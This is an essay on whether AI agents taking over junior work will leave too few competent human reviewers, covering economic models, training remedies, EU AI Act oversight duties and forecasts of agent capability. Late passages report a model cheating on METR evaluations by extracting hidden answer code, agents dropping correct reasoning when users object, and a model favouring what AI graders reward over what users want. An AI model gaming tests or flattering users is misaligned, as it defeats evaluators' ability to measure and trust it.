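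The paper doesn't estimate these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), education stays at 1, nobody uses simulation, and agents reduce juniors' practice from 1 to 0.25. Learning depends on the square root of practice, so it falls by half. Expertise then declines until people lose only as much each year as they learn, which happens at half the original level.

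The decline is slow. If *d* is 5% a year, the fraction of the original expertise left after *t* years is 0.5 + 0.5 × *e*^(−0.05*t*). That is about 89% after 5 years, 80% after 10 and 68% after 20. An employer might notice little wrong for the first few years, especially if agents were improving at the same time.

Simulation could make up for the loss. If σ is 0.5, 1.5 units of simulation are worth 0.75 units of real practice and bring the total back to 1. But trainees then spend 1.75 units of time practising instead of 1, and no customer pays for what they produce in a simulation. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a change from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", which again raises Becker's question of who pays for training.

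The results also depend heavily on γ. If practice matters much more than theory (γ = 0.2), the same cut eventually reduces expertise to 33% of its old level, compared with 76% if theory matters more (γ = 0.8). Catalini and colleagues say that for many important jobs no amount of education can fully replace practice. In their equation, that is strictly true only if practice and simulation fall to zero. With γ = 0.5, four times as much education would make up for the lost practice, but with γ = 0.2 it would take 256 times as much, which nobody could provide.

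Catalini and colleagues say that juniors learn by watching which details experts ignore, but the equation assumes people learn just as fast when there are few experts left to watch. Expertise could therefore fall faster than the equation predicts. The equation also counts every hour of practice equally, even after hundreds of repetitions of the same task. If agents mainly take over the repetitive hours, cutting practice by three-quarters might reduce learning much less than the equation predicts.

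Catalini and colleagues also assume that having a person check a task costs more as expertise falls. If expertise halves and wages stay the same, checking costs twice as much. Firms then have more reason to use another AI system to check the work, even though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Juniors might make up for lost practice by working on tasks that AI can't do yet. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), another theoretical paper, argues that eventually only such tasks will produce experts. These tasks are also a firm's hardest, so juniors working unaided will do them worse than seniors would. Firms used to get cheap labour in return for training, but a firm that wanted to train its own experts would now have to accept lower-quality work.

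### Experts who help to replace themselves

The problem that Catalini and colleagues describe affects experts as well as juniors. They call the experts' part of it the "Codifier's Curse." When an expert corrects an agent's mistake, the correction can become training data, so the better experts do their job, the more of it agents can learn. If a data scientist explains why a label leaks, for example, the next version of the agent may avoid that leak or find it without help.

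One expert can't stop this by turning down a well-paid job correcting AI systems. Few experts know something that nobody else knows, so the firm can hire another. Experts as a group might prefer to keep their knowledge scarce, but each of them gains by selling it before someone else does.

The Codifier's Curse may not make a shortage of reviewers worse. If agents learn what experts know, employers need fewer experts for the kinds of cases those experts have already handled. This reduces the demand for reviewers, while the Missing Junior Loop reduces the supply. A shortage would develop if supply fell faster than demand, or if the remaining cases were so unusual that only very experienced people could judge them.

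The curse could also discourage people from becoming experts. Someone who expects AI to absorb most of a profession's knowledge within ten years has little reason to spend eight years learning it. Catalini and colleagues don't measure how much expertise agents absorb from corrections, and a correction doesn't always include the expert's reasons.

### Why one firm can't solve the problem

In the models of Garicano and Rayo and of Ide, trainees would get more training if they could pay for it. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if they could. In its model, how fast anyone learns depends on how many tasks firms across the economy leave to people. One worker who accepts a lower salary doesn't change what thousands of firms automate, and one firm that keeps its entry-level jobs doesn't noticeably increase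 the number of experts it can later hire.

When learning on the job matters enough, this economy can settle into either of two states with the same technology. In the first, firms leave many tasks to people, who become skilled managers and use AI to create new work for the next generation. In the second, firms automate most entry-level tasks, so few people learn much and there are too few skilled managers to create new work. Cheaper AI makes the first state better and the second worse.

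Firms make about the same profit in both states, so they would have little reason to notice that they were in the worse one. Entry-level wages are higher in the worse state, since young people in the better one accept low pay because they expect to learn a lot. A graduate comparing starting salaries could therefore misjudge which economy offers the better career.

This result depends on people learning a lot on the job. When Afrouzi and colleagues assume less learning, the economy can settle into only one state. They solve the model with numerical examples and don't try to determine which state any real economy is in.

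### What evidence could test the models

The models describe different problems, and employment figures alone would miss some of them.

| Model | What reduces future expertise | Could junior employment stay the same? | What researchers would need to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Juniors' work no longer pays for their training | Not if training stops being profitable | What trained workers add beyond what AI does alone |
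| Ide | Fewer juniors learn from the best experts | Yes | Whom juniors work for, before and after automation |
| Catalini and colleagues | Juniors get less practice | Yes, if they do other work | What juniors do all day and what they can do later |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | All firms rely on skills that none of them has enough reason to build | Partly | Skills across a whole occupation |

The relative fall in junior employment since 2022 fits all four models, so it can't show which is right. It could also have happened if juniors' old tasks taught them very little and employers lost nothing by automating those tasks.

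All four depend on the assumption that people learn by working. The trial of programmers using an unfamiliar library supports this assumption for people who let AI do most of their thinking. But people can also learn from AI. Garicano mentions an experiment in which customer-support workers used an AI assistant that suggested answers. When it was switched off, they seemed to have learned from it. If AI helped people learn twice as fast, half as much practice might be enough.

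Some evidence suggests that it matters whom people learn from. Ide cites work by Emanuel and colleagues at a large American firm, where young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire these engineers away, so the firm that trained them lost some of the benefit, which is the risk Becker described. Ide also cites Oyer's finding that economists who graduated in years with few academic jobs started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

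Neither example involves AI. The only evidence that automation is moving juniors to less skilled mentors is press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide acknowledges that nobody has tracked this systematically. A smaller firm may give a junior more responsibility and more time with a senior, so it isn't necessarily a worse place to learn.

The assumption that juniors can't pay for training is partly right. People borrow for law school and business degrees, though Garicano notes that governments often guarantee the loans. It is harder to borrow to get through several years of low-paid work at a firm that promises to teach something no exam can test. The long hours juniors work at elite banks suggest that they will give up a lot to work with good people, although some may mainly want a famous name on their CV.

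Garicano and Rayo assume that AI first does what beginners can do and then gradually reaches higher levels. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because agents can write difficult code and still get simple things wrong, such as overlooking an item in a shopping cart. Juniors who could catch those mistakes would still have something to offer an employer in exchange for training. Garicano accepts that their model would not apply if anyone could correct the AI's mistakes. He thinks it fits law and consulting because people there need to know more than the AI to correct it.

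Firms may also have more reason to train reviewers than Becker's argument suggests. Part of a reviewer's skill is specific to the firm, such as knowing which old payroll system breaks when someone changes the date format. Workers also don't always leave for slightly better pay, particularly if they would have to move. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave, which gives those firms longer to earn back what they spend on training.

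### Would higher pay end the shortage?

If good reviewers become scarce, employers will probably have to pay them more. More young people will then want to become reviewers, experienced ones may put off retirement, and firms that can't afford to hire experts will have a reason to train their own. Professions have often grown this way without anyone planning it, so this is a serious objection to predictions of a lasting shortage.

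The models account for part of this. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a profession's ratio would go from 2 back to *e* if the value of a trained worker rose by 36% while AI stayed the same. Ide notes that a higher future value also makes trainees less likely to quit, because they have more to gain by finishing.

But most of the higher pay goes to the person who was trained. If rivals offer reviewers 36% more, the firm that trained them has to match the offer to keep them. Trainees have a stronger reason to learn but still can't pay for their training, and the employer loses more if a rival hires them away. Higher pay would do the most to increase training where trainees can afford to accept low wages for a while, or where the employer can count on them to stay.

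Pay will also rise only if employers know they are short of skilled reviewers. In the earlier example, reviewer B approved more work than reviewer A and caused fewer delays but missed three times as many flawed outputs. An employer that can't tell that A catches more flaws won't pay A more. It may think it has plenty of reviewers because people willing to approve work are easy to find. This is less of a problem where faults soon become obvious, as in payroll.

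Today's experts can also hide a coming shortage. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that much of the current gain from AI comes from people who developed their judgment before AI existed. They know what to ask for and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. While they are still working, a firm that has stopped training juniors can do as well as one that hasn't, at lower cost. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) likewise argues that firms save money at once but lose expertise only later.

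Even after pay rises, expertise may take a long time to recover. In the illustrative version of Catalini and colleagues' equation, expertise falls to 80% of its old level after ten years of reduced practice. If employers then restored all the lost practice, expertise would be back to only 88% after another ten years. For expertise to recover fully within five years, juniors would need almost three times the original amount of practice. Even these recovery times are optimistic, because the equation assumes that new practice adds expertise immediately, whereas a firm may wait years before it trusts a new recruit to review anything important.

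If every firm started training reviewers only once there was a shortage, too many might qualify at once, and firms might then cut training again. Afrouzi and colleagues describe a model by Friebel and others in which firms swing in a similar way between having many juniors and few, because they adjust hiring to today's AI while the juniors they hire take years to become seniors.

Employers might also respond to expensive reviewers by buying better AI tools instead of training people. That would be sensible if the tools worked well enough, but a firm that expects better tools may stop training people before it knows whether the tools will improve. Young people face the same uncertainty, and good pay today may not persuade them to enter a profession they expect AI to take over.

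A lasting shortage of reviewers is most likely where people take many years to learn to review, can easily take their skills elsewhere, and mistakes in their work stay hidden for a long time. Reviewing the safety of a complex system may meet all three conditions. Higher pay should correct most of a shortage before it does much damage where people can learn to review within a year or two and mistakes show up quickly.

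## What could keep up the supply of competent reviewers?

Higher pay may persuade more people to become reviewers, but someone still has to teach them, and agents now do much of the work that juniors used to practise on. Several people have proposed ways to replace that practice. Few employers have tried these methods, and no trial appears to have shown that any of them produces better reviewers of agents' work.

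### Employers that still hire juniors

Firms can train future reviewers only if they hire junior staff. Some large employers are still recruiting. In June 2026, Bank of America was about to take on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits from universities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America Bucks AI Job Fears With 2,000 Summer Interns* (2026). McKinsey says this matches the bank's hiring in 2025. Fortune (2026) lists it among the banks that are still recruiting while graduates in general find it harder to get into the industry. Fortune also reports that bankers broadly accept that juniors need to build presentations and valuation models to learn, even if AI could do that work for them.

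Bank of America describes its hiring as "intentional and long term" in *BofA to Welcome Nearly 4,000 Summer Interns and Campus Recruits* (2026). But half of the 4,000 are interns, who may not get permanent jobs. In *Banking MDs have cautionary words for interns* (eFinancialCareers, 2026), an anonymous managing director said this year's interns would be "lucky to get an offer at all". That is one person's opinion about the industry, so it's weak evidence about any particular bank. The recruitment figures also don't show what work the recruits will do, which matters more for whether they can review work in five years.

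### Learning beside a senior engineer

In nursing, a preceptor is an experienced nurse who supervises a new one until the new nurse can work alone. Russinovich and Hanselman, both senior engineers at Microsoft, propose in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* that software firms copy this. Firms would train some of their senior engineers as preceptors and give each of them three to five juniors, who would work on a real product for at least a year. The juniors would instruct agents, look for bugs and review code alongside the preceptor, who would explain the reasoning behind each judgment.

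In one of their examples, a program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that appears when two parts of a program happen to act in the wrong order. The agent's solution was to add a brief pause. This can stop the crash from showing up in tests without removing its cause, so a junior might well accept it. When an engineer objected, the agent admitted that its reasoning was wrong. But agents also abandon correct reasoning when users object, so a junior can't tell who is right just by arguing. A preceptor could instead teach the junior to add pauses that make the crash happen reliably and then see whether a proposed repair stops it.

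Russinovich and Hanselman also suggest a setting for juniors in which the coding assistant asks questions before writing code, quizzes them on the main decisions and tracks what they find difficult. Preceptors would read these conversations to see where a junior needs help. The Turkish school experiment offers some indirect support for this part of the proposal, since the AI tutor that gave hints didn't harm students' later results.

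The employer funds all this, and the main expense is senior engineers' time. Russinovich and Hanselman say that juniors will reduce a team's capacity at first. They also say that software firms have commonly had about ten juniors for each technical lead. If every lead became a preceptor with four juniors, a firm with that ratio would train 60% fewer people at a time, or need two and a half times as many leads to train the same number.

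Patri (2026), a family doctor who helps run a residency programme, also had too few teachers and developed a system in which senior residents teach junior ones under faculty guidance. A software firm could similarly have engineers in their third or fourth year teach newer ones. This would save experts' time, but juniors would get more of their teaching from people who are still learning, which is the danger in Ide's model of automation.

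The preceptor programme is still a proposal. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the article proposing it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece, and the article's evidence is mostly about the problem. The proposal also assumes that preceptors and juniors can use AI almost without limit. Microsoft sells AI tools, and a small firm might find that much use expensive.

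### A residency for office workers

Molly Kinder, who studies AI's effects on work, would go further and make learning the main purpose of a junior's job. She points out in Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* that medical residents examine patients and propose treatments from the start, while senior doctors supervise them, explain their own reasoning and gradually let them do more alone. A junior lawyer in a similar programme would attend negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and slowly take over cases, and a mentor would review the junior's decisions afterwards. The firm would judge the programme by what the junior learned, not by hours billed to clients.

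Someone has to pay for work that clients won't pay for. American taxpayers subsidise hospitals' training costs through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, because everyone benefits from competent doctors. Kinder doesn't think taxpayers should do the same for law or consulting firms. She proposes that firms that automate their entry-level jobs pay into a fund for residencies across many industries. She compares it to Britain's apprenticeship levy, a small payroll tax on larger employers, who can get the money back only by spending it on approved training.

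A shared fund is the most direct answer to poaching, because a firm that hires trained people from its rivals has helped to pay for their training. It could also be affordable. Suppose each trainee costs $40,000 a year more than their work brings in, as in the earlier example of an accounting firm, and the profession needs one trainee for every 20 other employees, who earn $100,000 on average. A levy of about 2% of payroll would cover the loss.

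Deciding who owes money would be harder. A firm that replaces 50 junior analysts with agents would clearly owe money, but a new firm that never employed any juniors might owe nothing. A levy on all large payrolls would avoid this dispute, but a firm with ten employees and a thousand agents has a small payroll, so it would pay little even though it needs good reviewers. A fund could also pay for a lot of training unrelated to judging agents' work, unless somebody sets a standard for what trainees should be able to do at the end.

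Medicine also has an advantage in keeping trainees that other professions would find hard to copy. American doctors generally can't get a full licence without doing at least part of a residency, so a trainee who leaves early gives up a great deal. A junior programmer needs no licence and can leave whenever a rival company offers more money.

Medical Economics (2026) argues that residency protects medicine from losing its experts, because residents see many cases, get feedback and take on responsibility gradually. But the surgical trainees Beane studied were also in formal training programmes, and they still mostly watched once the robots arrived. Trainees in office residencies could end up watching too if agents let seniors finish the work faster alone. Counting the cases each trainee had actually handled would at least reveal the problem. Kinder's proposal is so far an opinion article, and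 its evidence comes from how medicine trains doctors.

### Trying the task before seeing the AI's answer

Juniors could also do some tasks twice, first without AI and then with the AI's version beside their own. McKinsey calls this the "answer-key model". The AI marks the junior's attempt, and a manager then discusses the differences with the junior.

McKinsey describes an unnamed property firm whose AI agent wrote more thorough assessments of local markets than a new employee could. The firm still sent its juniors to walk around the neighbourhoods, study the traffic and write their own assessments before comparing them with the agent's. The comparison could teach juniors to look for things they had missed, such as a planned road, and show them something about what the agent tends to miss, such as empty shops on one street.

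This method could have helped with the employee-departure task. Anyone trying to build that model by hand has to look for a column that records who left, and might then notice that it's missing. Many of the participants, working with an agent, never asked whether the data had such a column.

McKinsey cites some medical studies in support. Simply having access to a language model hardly improved doctors' diagnoses in the long run, but when doctors had to compare their reasoning with the model's and reconcile the two, they later did as well as the model alone. In another experiment, first-year medical students spent five days answering questions about AI-generated cases, with automated feedback. They then did better than second-year students at the diagnoses they had practised, and were still ahead two weeks later. The comparison overstates the method's benefit a little, because the first-years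 were tested on exactly what they had just studied, but it does suggest people can learn quickly by attempting a case and finding out what they got wrong.

McKinsey also suggests measuring juniors' progress by how far their answers differ from the AI's, on the theory that the difference shrinks as their judgment improves. This would be a poor way to train reviewers. Suppose an AI system values 100 buildings and gets ten of them badly wrong. A junior who values all 100 correctly will disagree with the AI ten times, and so will score worse than a junior who has learned to think exactly like the AI and would catch none of its mistakes. It would be better to compare both sets of answers with something independent, such as the buildings' later sale prices. Where nothing like that exists, an expert has to decide who was right.

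The employer pays for the extra hours, but can limit the cost by choosing a few tasks a month that still teach the junior something. It also has to ensure the junior tries each of these tasks without AI first, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI after being told not to. McKinsey warns that comparing answers can overwhelm beginners, who may need some ordinary teaching first. The account of the property firm also comes from McKinsey, which advises companies on reorganising such jobs, and it gives no figures for how much the juniors improved.

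### Practising on simulated cases

Real work is a slow way to learn about rare faults. If 5% of an agent's outputs are flawed, a junior who reviews ten a week will see about 26 flawed outputs in a year, and will learn nothing from the ones that they and everyone else miss. With practice cases, half of them flawed, the junior would see the same number in just over five weeks at the same pace. Whoever made the cases knows where the faults are, so the junior can find out about every one they missed.

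Bank of America already uses simulations on a large scale, though for a different skill. In *AI Adoption by BofA's Global Workforce Improves Productivity, Client Service* (2025), the bank says that its employees completed over a million simulated conversations with clients in 2024. American Banker's *Bank of America is using AI and metaverse to train new hires* explains that one bot plays the client while another coaches the employee on how to respond. New employees can also use a virtual-reality headset to practice situations in a bank branch, such as a customer asking for a large sum of money.

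The bank now wants to use simulation to replace some of what juniors used to learn from routine work. McKinsey quotes Josh Bronstein, the bank's head of global talent, as saying that recruits need simulated experience quickly so that they develop the judgment they would otherwise have gained in their first year or two. The bank's figures show how many simulations people finished, but not whether their skills improved. Having a good conversation with a customer also takes different skills from finding a mistake in a valuation model.

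Simulated cases would have to be realistic enough to teach the right lessons. In Catalini and colleagues' model, an hour of simulation can be worth less than an hour of real practice, and cases full of obvious mistakes might be worth very little. The best cases probably come from an employer's own history, such as agents' outputs that passed review and later caused trouble. Juniors would also need some practice with sets in which faults are rare, or they might expect faults too often and reject too much sound work. Experts would have to write the cases, but many juniors could then use them. Firms in the same field could share the cost, although few would want competitors to see their mistakes.

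### Keeping some work free of automation

Pilots have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do much of the flying but pilots must be able to take over. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, published alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets. Its current circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says that each pilot should know where the aircraft is and where it should be going, and be fully capable of flying it there by hand. This applies to the monitoring pilot as well as the one at the controls, so the person checking the work should also be able to do it.

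In a circular, the FAA advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, so that they stay proficient. Airlines must by law train pilots in manual flying and monitoring, but they don't have to use the circular's methods. The FAA bases its guidance on studies of accidents and incidents in which poor control of the flightpath played a part. These studies give good reason to think manual skill matters, but they don't show how much practice is enough.

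An employer could set aside one working day in 20 on which its reviewers work without agents. If agents make people three times as productive, this would reduce total output by only about 3%, because people would still produce a third of the usual amount on that day. The employer should choose tasks where a slow or imperfect result does little harm, and make sure that people practise the thinking. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks than with the controls, so a programmer who spends the day typing out a design that an agent made is probably practising the wrong thing.

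The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason not to expect too much from regular unaided practice. After AI arrived at the four centres, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without it, far more than one day in 20, but they found fewer growths in those examinations than before. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. However, that work wasn't designed to maintain the doctors' skills, and nobody told them what they had missed, so practice with feedback might work better.

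This kind of practice mainly helps people who are already experts. A junior who spends one day a month working by hand would take years to get as much practice as earlier juniors got in a few months.

### What the law asks of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the competence of people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It divides responsibility for meeting these rules between the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it.

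*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

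*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This covers several weaknesses in ordinary review, including reviewers who see a problem but have no power to stop the work.

But the law leaves "necessary competence" vague. These articles don't require an exam, a set number of years' experience or a minimum detection rate, so an employer might think a one-day course is enough. The experiments with clinicians also suggest that telling people about automation bias does little to prevent it. The two-person rule could help more, as long as the two people don't tend to miss the same errors.

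None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and public authorities must make systems meant for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

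The same regulation also weakened a more general duty. Companies that develop or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Most office work that agents do, such as writing ordinary software and forecasting sales, isn't high-risk under the Act, but professional rules cover some of it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, which most American states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers who supervise nonlawyer assistants to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistants' work is compatible with the lawyers' own professional duties. In 2024 the association advised that lawyers' duties of supervision also cover their firms' use of generative AI, so a lawyer who files a brief written by an agent is responsible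 for any invented cases in it.

Rules like these give employers a reason to keep qualified people, but they don't produce any. If many firms suddenly have to show that their overseers are competent, they will find it quicker to hire from each other than to train people, and poaching could get worse.

### Cost, speed and poaching

Nobody has measured how long any of these methods takes to produce a competent reviewer, so the times below are rough guesses.

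| Remedy | Main cost | Who pays | When it could produce a reviewer | Effect on poaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceptors | Seniors' time and lower output at first | Employer | After a year or more | Small, if good mentoring persuades people to stay |
| Residencies with a shared fund | Trainees' pay and seniors' time | Many employers | After several years | Large, if employers who don't train also pay |
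| Unaided attempt first | Extra hours on each task | Employer | Unknown | None |
| Simulated cases | Experts' time to write them | Employer, or several together | Within months for familiar faults | Small, if firms share the cost |
| Regular work without agents | A little lost output | Employer | At once, but only by keeping experts in practice | None |
| Legal duties | Training and paperwork | Users and developers of AI | Not by themselves | Could make it worse |

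McKinsey thinks employers worry too much about poaching, because judgment learned from a firm's own cases and records is worth less elsewhere. But only part of what a reviewer learns is specific to one firm. LeadDev suggests that firms should see mentoring as a way to keep people, which is plausible but needs testing.

Suppose a firm loses $40,000 a year on each trainee for two years, then gains $30,000 a year for as long as the trainee stays, because some of the trainee's skill is useful only at that firm. If every trainee stays, the firm recovers its money two years and eight months after training ends. If half leave as soon as they qualify, the others have to stay for more than five years for the firm to break even. If half still left but a shared fund covered three-quarters of the loss, the others would have to stay only 16 months.

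A firm can therefore start using the cheaper methods by itself. Its juniors could attempt some tasks unaided and practise on cases with known faults, and a senior could go through both with them. Where people can learn to review within a year or two, this might be enough training, provided the firm tests whether they catch more faults. Where learning takes many years, a single firm is unlikely to get its money back, and some kind of shared funding looks necessary.

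## Will human reviewers still be needed if a shortage comes?

A junior who starts work in 2026 may need five years or more to become a good reviewer, while new AI models come out every few months. By 2031, AI systems might review work better than any person can. Employers would then have no use for the reviewers they had trained, and young people would have spent years learning a skill that nobody would pay for.

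The most serious objection to worrying about a shortage of human reviewers is that AI may be able to replace them by the time it comes. This objection would hold even if today's AI reviewers were poor, as long as they improve faster than people learn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI models already criticised scientific papers at least about as well as each paper's best human reviewer. A company can also run thousands of copies of a good AI reviewer without training each one individually, as it must with people.

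### What METR's trend implies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how fast agents are improving. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%.

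In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's horizon at 80% success as only about 4 hours. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven months.

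If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years and grows by a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768. In the table, the horizon starts at 16 hours and a year's work is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | 50% horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 | 262 years of work |
| 4.5 months | 13.3 | 83 years of work |
| 7 months | 8.6 | 3 years of work |

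Nobody has spent 262 years on a task, so the top figure is hard to interpret. The differences between the rows also show how much the figures depend on the trend continuing at exactly its recent pace. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

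Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Errors in the horizons matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of progress.

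### Doing a task and reviewing it

METR's horizons measure how well agents do tasks, not how well they review work. An agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time, so someone has to identify the failures. If reviewer A from the earlier example, who catches 80% of flawed outputs and rejects 10% of sound ones, checked this agent's work, 18% of the accepted outputs would still be flawed.

Running the agent several times and comparing its answers would help with only some of these failures. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If an agent makes the same mistake in every run, its answers will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

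METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out the unwritten requirements that often make review hard. METR says agents do worse when tasks are messier or when somebody judges the result as a whole. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scoring arguments is more like reviewing than writing code is, but how well AI scores philosophy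 may be a poor guide to how well it can review a payroll program.

METR still relies on human reviewers to produce its figures. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) warned that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the cheating was detected and treated.

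### Fast and slow forecasts

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project no longer rely mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to fully automated coding.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast when a company would prefer having only AIs as researchers to having a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

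| Forecaster | When AI could replace a company's AI researchers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 | AI companies' accounts of their own progress, and METR's report |
| Naam | No date, but he doubts that it is imminent | Success rates on real work at OpenAI and Google |

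Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the METR report. They found that the company's benchmark scores had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but cautions that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

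Naam argues that agents do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. If the length of real tasks agents can handle doubled every four months, it would reach those benchmark estimates in under two years, so his more important claim is that this length is also growing more slowly than it does on benchmarks. Getting from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes just over seven doublings, which is less than two and a half years at four months each but about seven years at a year each.

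OpenAI's figures also give a much less dramatic extrapolation than METR's. Its agents failed on 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54% in October. If failures kept falling at the same proportional rate, agents would still fail on one task in 20 almost four years later. This projection is no more reliable than the 262-year figure, especially as staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did real work at Epoch AI to the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

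Forecasts can change much faster than a junior can learn the job. In August, Kokotajlo gave AI that could replace human researchers a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

Even if that forecast is right, companies may still need human reviewers. A company could prefer AI researchers to people working without AI and still get the best results when people check the AI's work. But AI that could do all white-collar work better than top experts would presumably be better at reviewing too.

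### What might people still have to review?

One reason to expect people to keep a role is that someone has to be legally responsible for agents' work. A court can't disbar an agent, so the lawyer who uses one remains responsible for what it produces. But someone can be responsible for work without checking it or being able to find its mistakes. A car maker is liable for faulty brakes even if no engineer looks at every brake pad. Catalini and colleagues expect a market in which firms insure the results of agents' work. An insurer might prefer AI review if it led to fewer claims, although where failures are rare and disastrous, the insurer would have few claims to learn from.

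Rules requiring independent audits would do more to keep skilled reviewers employed. Such requirements for AI companies are slowly taking shape in US state laws and agreements with the White House, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). For now, auditors get access only if the companies allow it.

People also have to decide what they want, and an agent that can solve very hard problems may still misunderstand them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to work out what the user wanted but is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression of one model, and later models may ask better questions. But even a perfect agent can't decide how many false alarms a hospital should accept to miss fewer cancers.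 That choice requires understanding medicine and patients, though not necessarily the skill to find a fault in the hospital's software. People will probably still be needed to make such choices, but this may take fewer technical experts than reviewing does now.

A third reply is that an AI checker may share the mistakes of the agent it checks. This also makes it hard to know when AI has become the better reviewer. Where results are easy to test, an employer can count the faults that each reviewer missed. Where they aren't, it usually has to compare the AI's judgments with experts' judgments, and find another way to tell who is right when they disagree. If the experts have retired without replacements, nobody may be able to tell whether the AI is better than they were. This is a reason to keep some excellent experts in every field, but not to have people review everything. Cho and Sun's method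 needed experts to judge only a sample of answers.

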